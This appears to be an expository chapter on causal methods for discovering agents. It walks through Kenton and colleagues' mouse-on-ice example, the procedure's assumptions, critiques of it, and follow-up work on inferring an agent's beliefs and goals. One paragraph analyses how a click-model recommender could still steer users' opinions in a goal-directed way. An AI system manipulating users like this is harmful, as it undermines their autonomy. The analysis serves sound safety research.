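A causal game specifies from the start which variables are decisions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how an experimenter could discover which variables these are. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They therefore test for agency by checking for the same kind of adaptation that makes an economist's forecast wrong.

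A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues classify most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The finished policy doesn't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

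Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. In general, the advantage of going right is

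$$(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

Changing q to 0.1, or p to 0.25, makes left the better choice. Changing both makes right better again.

The experimenter wants to recover the mouse's role without assuming it. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Find the arrows.** For each pair of nodes in the mechanised graph, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. Changing either p or q alters the mouse's rule, so arrows run to that rule from the mechanisms of X and U.
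2. **Separate ends from means.** For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response survives when the first variable no longer affects anything downstream. Then check whether it disappears when the second variable no longer affects anything downstream. An arrow that passes both tests is "terminal".
3. **Label the variables.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

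If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The arrow from the mechanism of X is therefore not terminal, and position matters to the mouse only as a means. The arrow from the mechanism of U passes the first test because utility has nothing downstream of it. It passes the second because the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location once its choice no longer affects its position. The procedure labels D a decision and U its utility.

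The mouse must be able to learn about changes to the mechanisms, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice many times. An intervention on a mechanism lasts through all the rounds, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an ordinary variable happens in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse can't respond to it. The first amounts to an announced intervention, except that the mouse learns about it from experience, and the second amounts to a hidden one.

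### When the procedure gives the right answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct game under five assumptions:

- Every decision can affect one of its agent's utilities through the ordinary graph, and separate agents don't share utilities or otherwise overlap in a way that would merge them.
- Agents respond optimally in every situation, whatever mechanisms the experimenter imposes.
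- An agent breaks ties in a fixed way, so it never changes its rule without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt in the way that produces terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

The fourth assumption nearly restates the definition. It assumes that only decisions adapt to their consequences, so the theorem can't show that everything that adapts this way should be called an agent.

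The first assumption excludes some ordinary situations. If a robot and a human have the same utility, the procedure counts them as one agent. If Ann's decision affects only Ben's payoff, and Ben's decision affects only Ann's, the procedure can fail to identify Ann as an agent. Her rule might still influence her payoff by changing Ben's rule, but the second and third assumptions prevent this.

The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the graph. If the graph leaves out a utility but includes its causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. Some learning systems have one part that acts and another that estimates how good each action will be. A detailed graph of such a system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser graph contains only one.

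The mechanised graph can also show a response that the ordinary graph omits. Researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. The ordinary graph seemed to support this. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, which would in turn change the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender could then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. They accept the analysis based on the ordinary graph only if no mechanisms other than decision rules respond to other mechanisms.

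### Mechanisms that nobody can reach

A critic in an online discussion of the paper objected that an experimenter may be unable to make the changes the experiments require. The critic argued that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if we can't intervene on it and can observe it only through the variable it controls. In the mouse example, the critic would place all three mechanisms in the mouse's brain. The mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it, so the critic thought the arrows should run from what the mouse experiences to its picture of the mechanisms, not the other way round.

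The slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's belief about it are two variables. An experimenter can change the ice without the mouse knowing, or give the mouse a false belief about ice that hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues can represent both with one node in their graph because they assume that the mouse has already learned about the change. This is reasonable for a mouse that has had hundreds of trials, but less so for consumers hearing about a new tax, whose response will depend on what they believe about it. To model the consumers, the experimenter would need a separate node for their belief and a way to influence or measure it.

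The same critic pointed out that people can change their rule after a single event, so a hidden intervention stays hidden only until somebody notices it, and the line between ordinary variables and mechanisms becomes less clear. Another participant doubted that the formal definition determines what counts as a policy in a physical system, and asked whether a spinal reflex is one. A member of the research team answered that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat does from its designers. The team member also said that the experiments are valuable mainly because somebody could run them in principle, which gives the arrows a clear meaning even when nobody can run them in practice.

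### Inferring beliefs and goals from responses

Once an experimenter has found an agent, its responses can also reveal what it believes and wants. *Subjective Causality* (2024) shows how to identify a decision-maker's causal beliefs from their preferences between interventions. For example, if a central banker cares only about unemployment and prefers to set the interest rate at 2% rather than 4%, they must believe that the rate affects unemployment. The method identifies the banker's beliefs about the economy, which may be false.

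In their theorem, Richens and Everitt also infer a causal model from an agent's choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the agent is told which intervention is in force before it responds. The inference would fail if the interventions were hidden from the agent, because it would have no reason to change its policy.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers how far an observer can predict an AI system's choices in new environments. It assumes that the system behaves as if it had a structural causal model of the world, and uses identification theory to derive bounds on the system's decisions. For example, two systems that explain the table of smoking and cancer with different causal graphs would make the same predictions from the table but might decide differently about whether to smoke.

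Goals can be uncertain as well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. It measures, roughly, how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal. The measure works for a known utility function, a range of possible ones, or a set of variables that the system might care about. A high score could still come from a frozen policy that would not change if its actions began to have different effects. Testing whether the system adapts requires an intervention that it has a chance to learn about.
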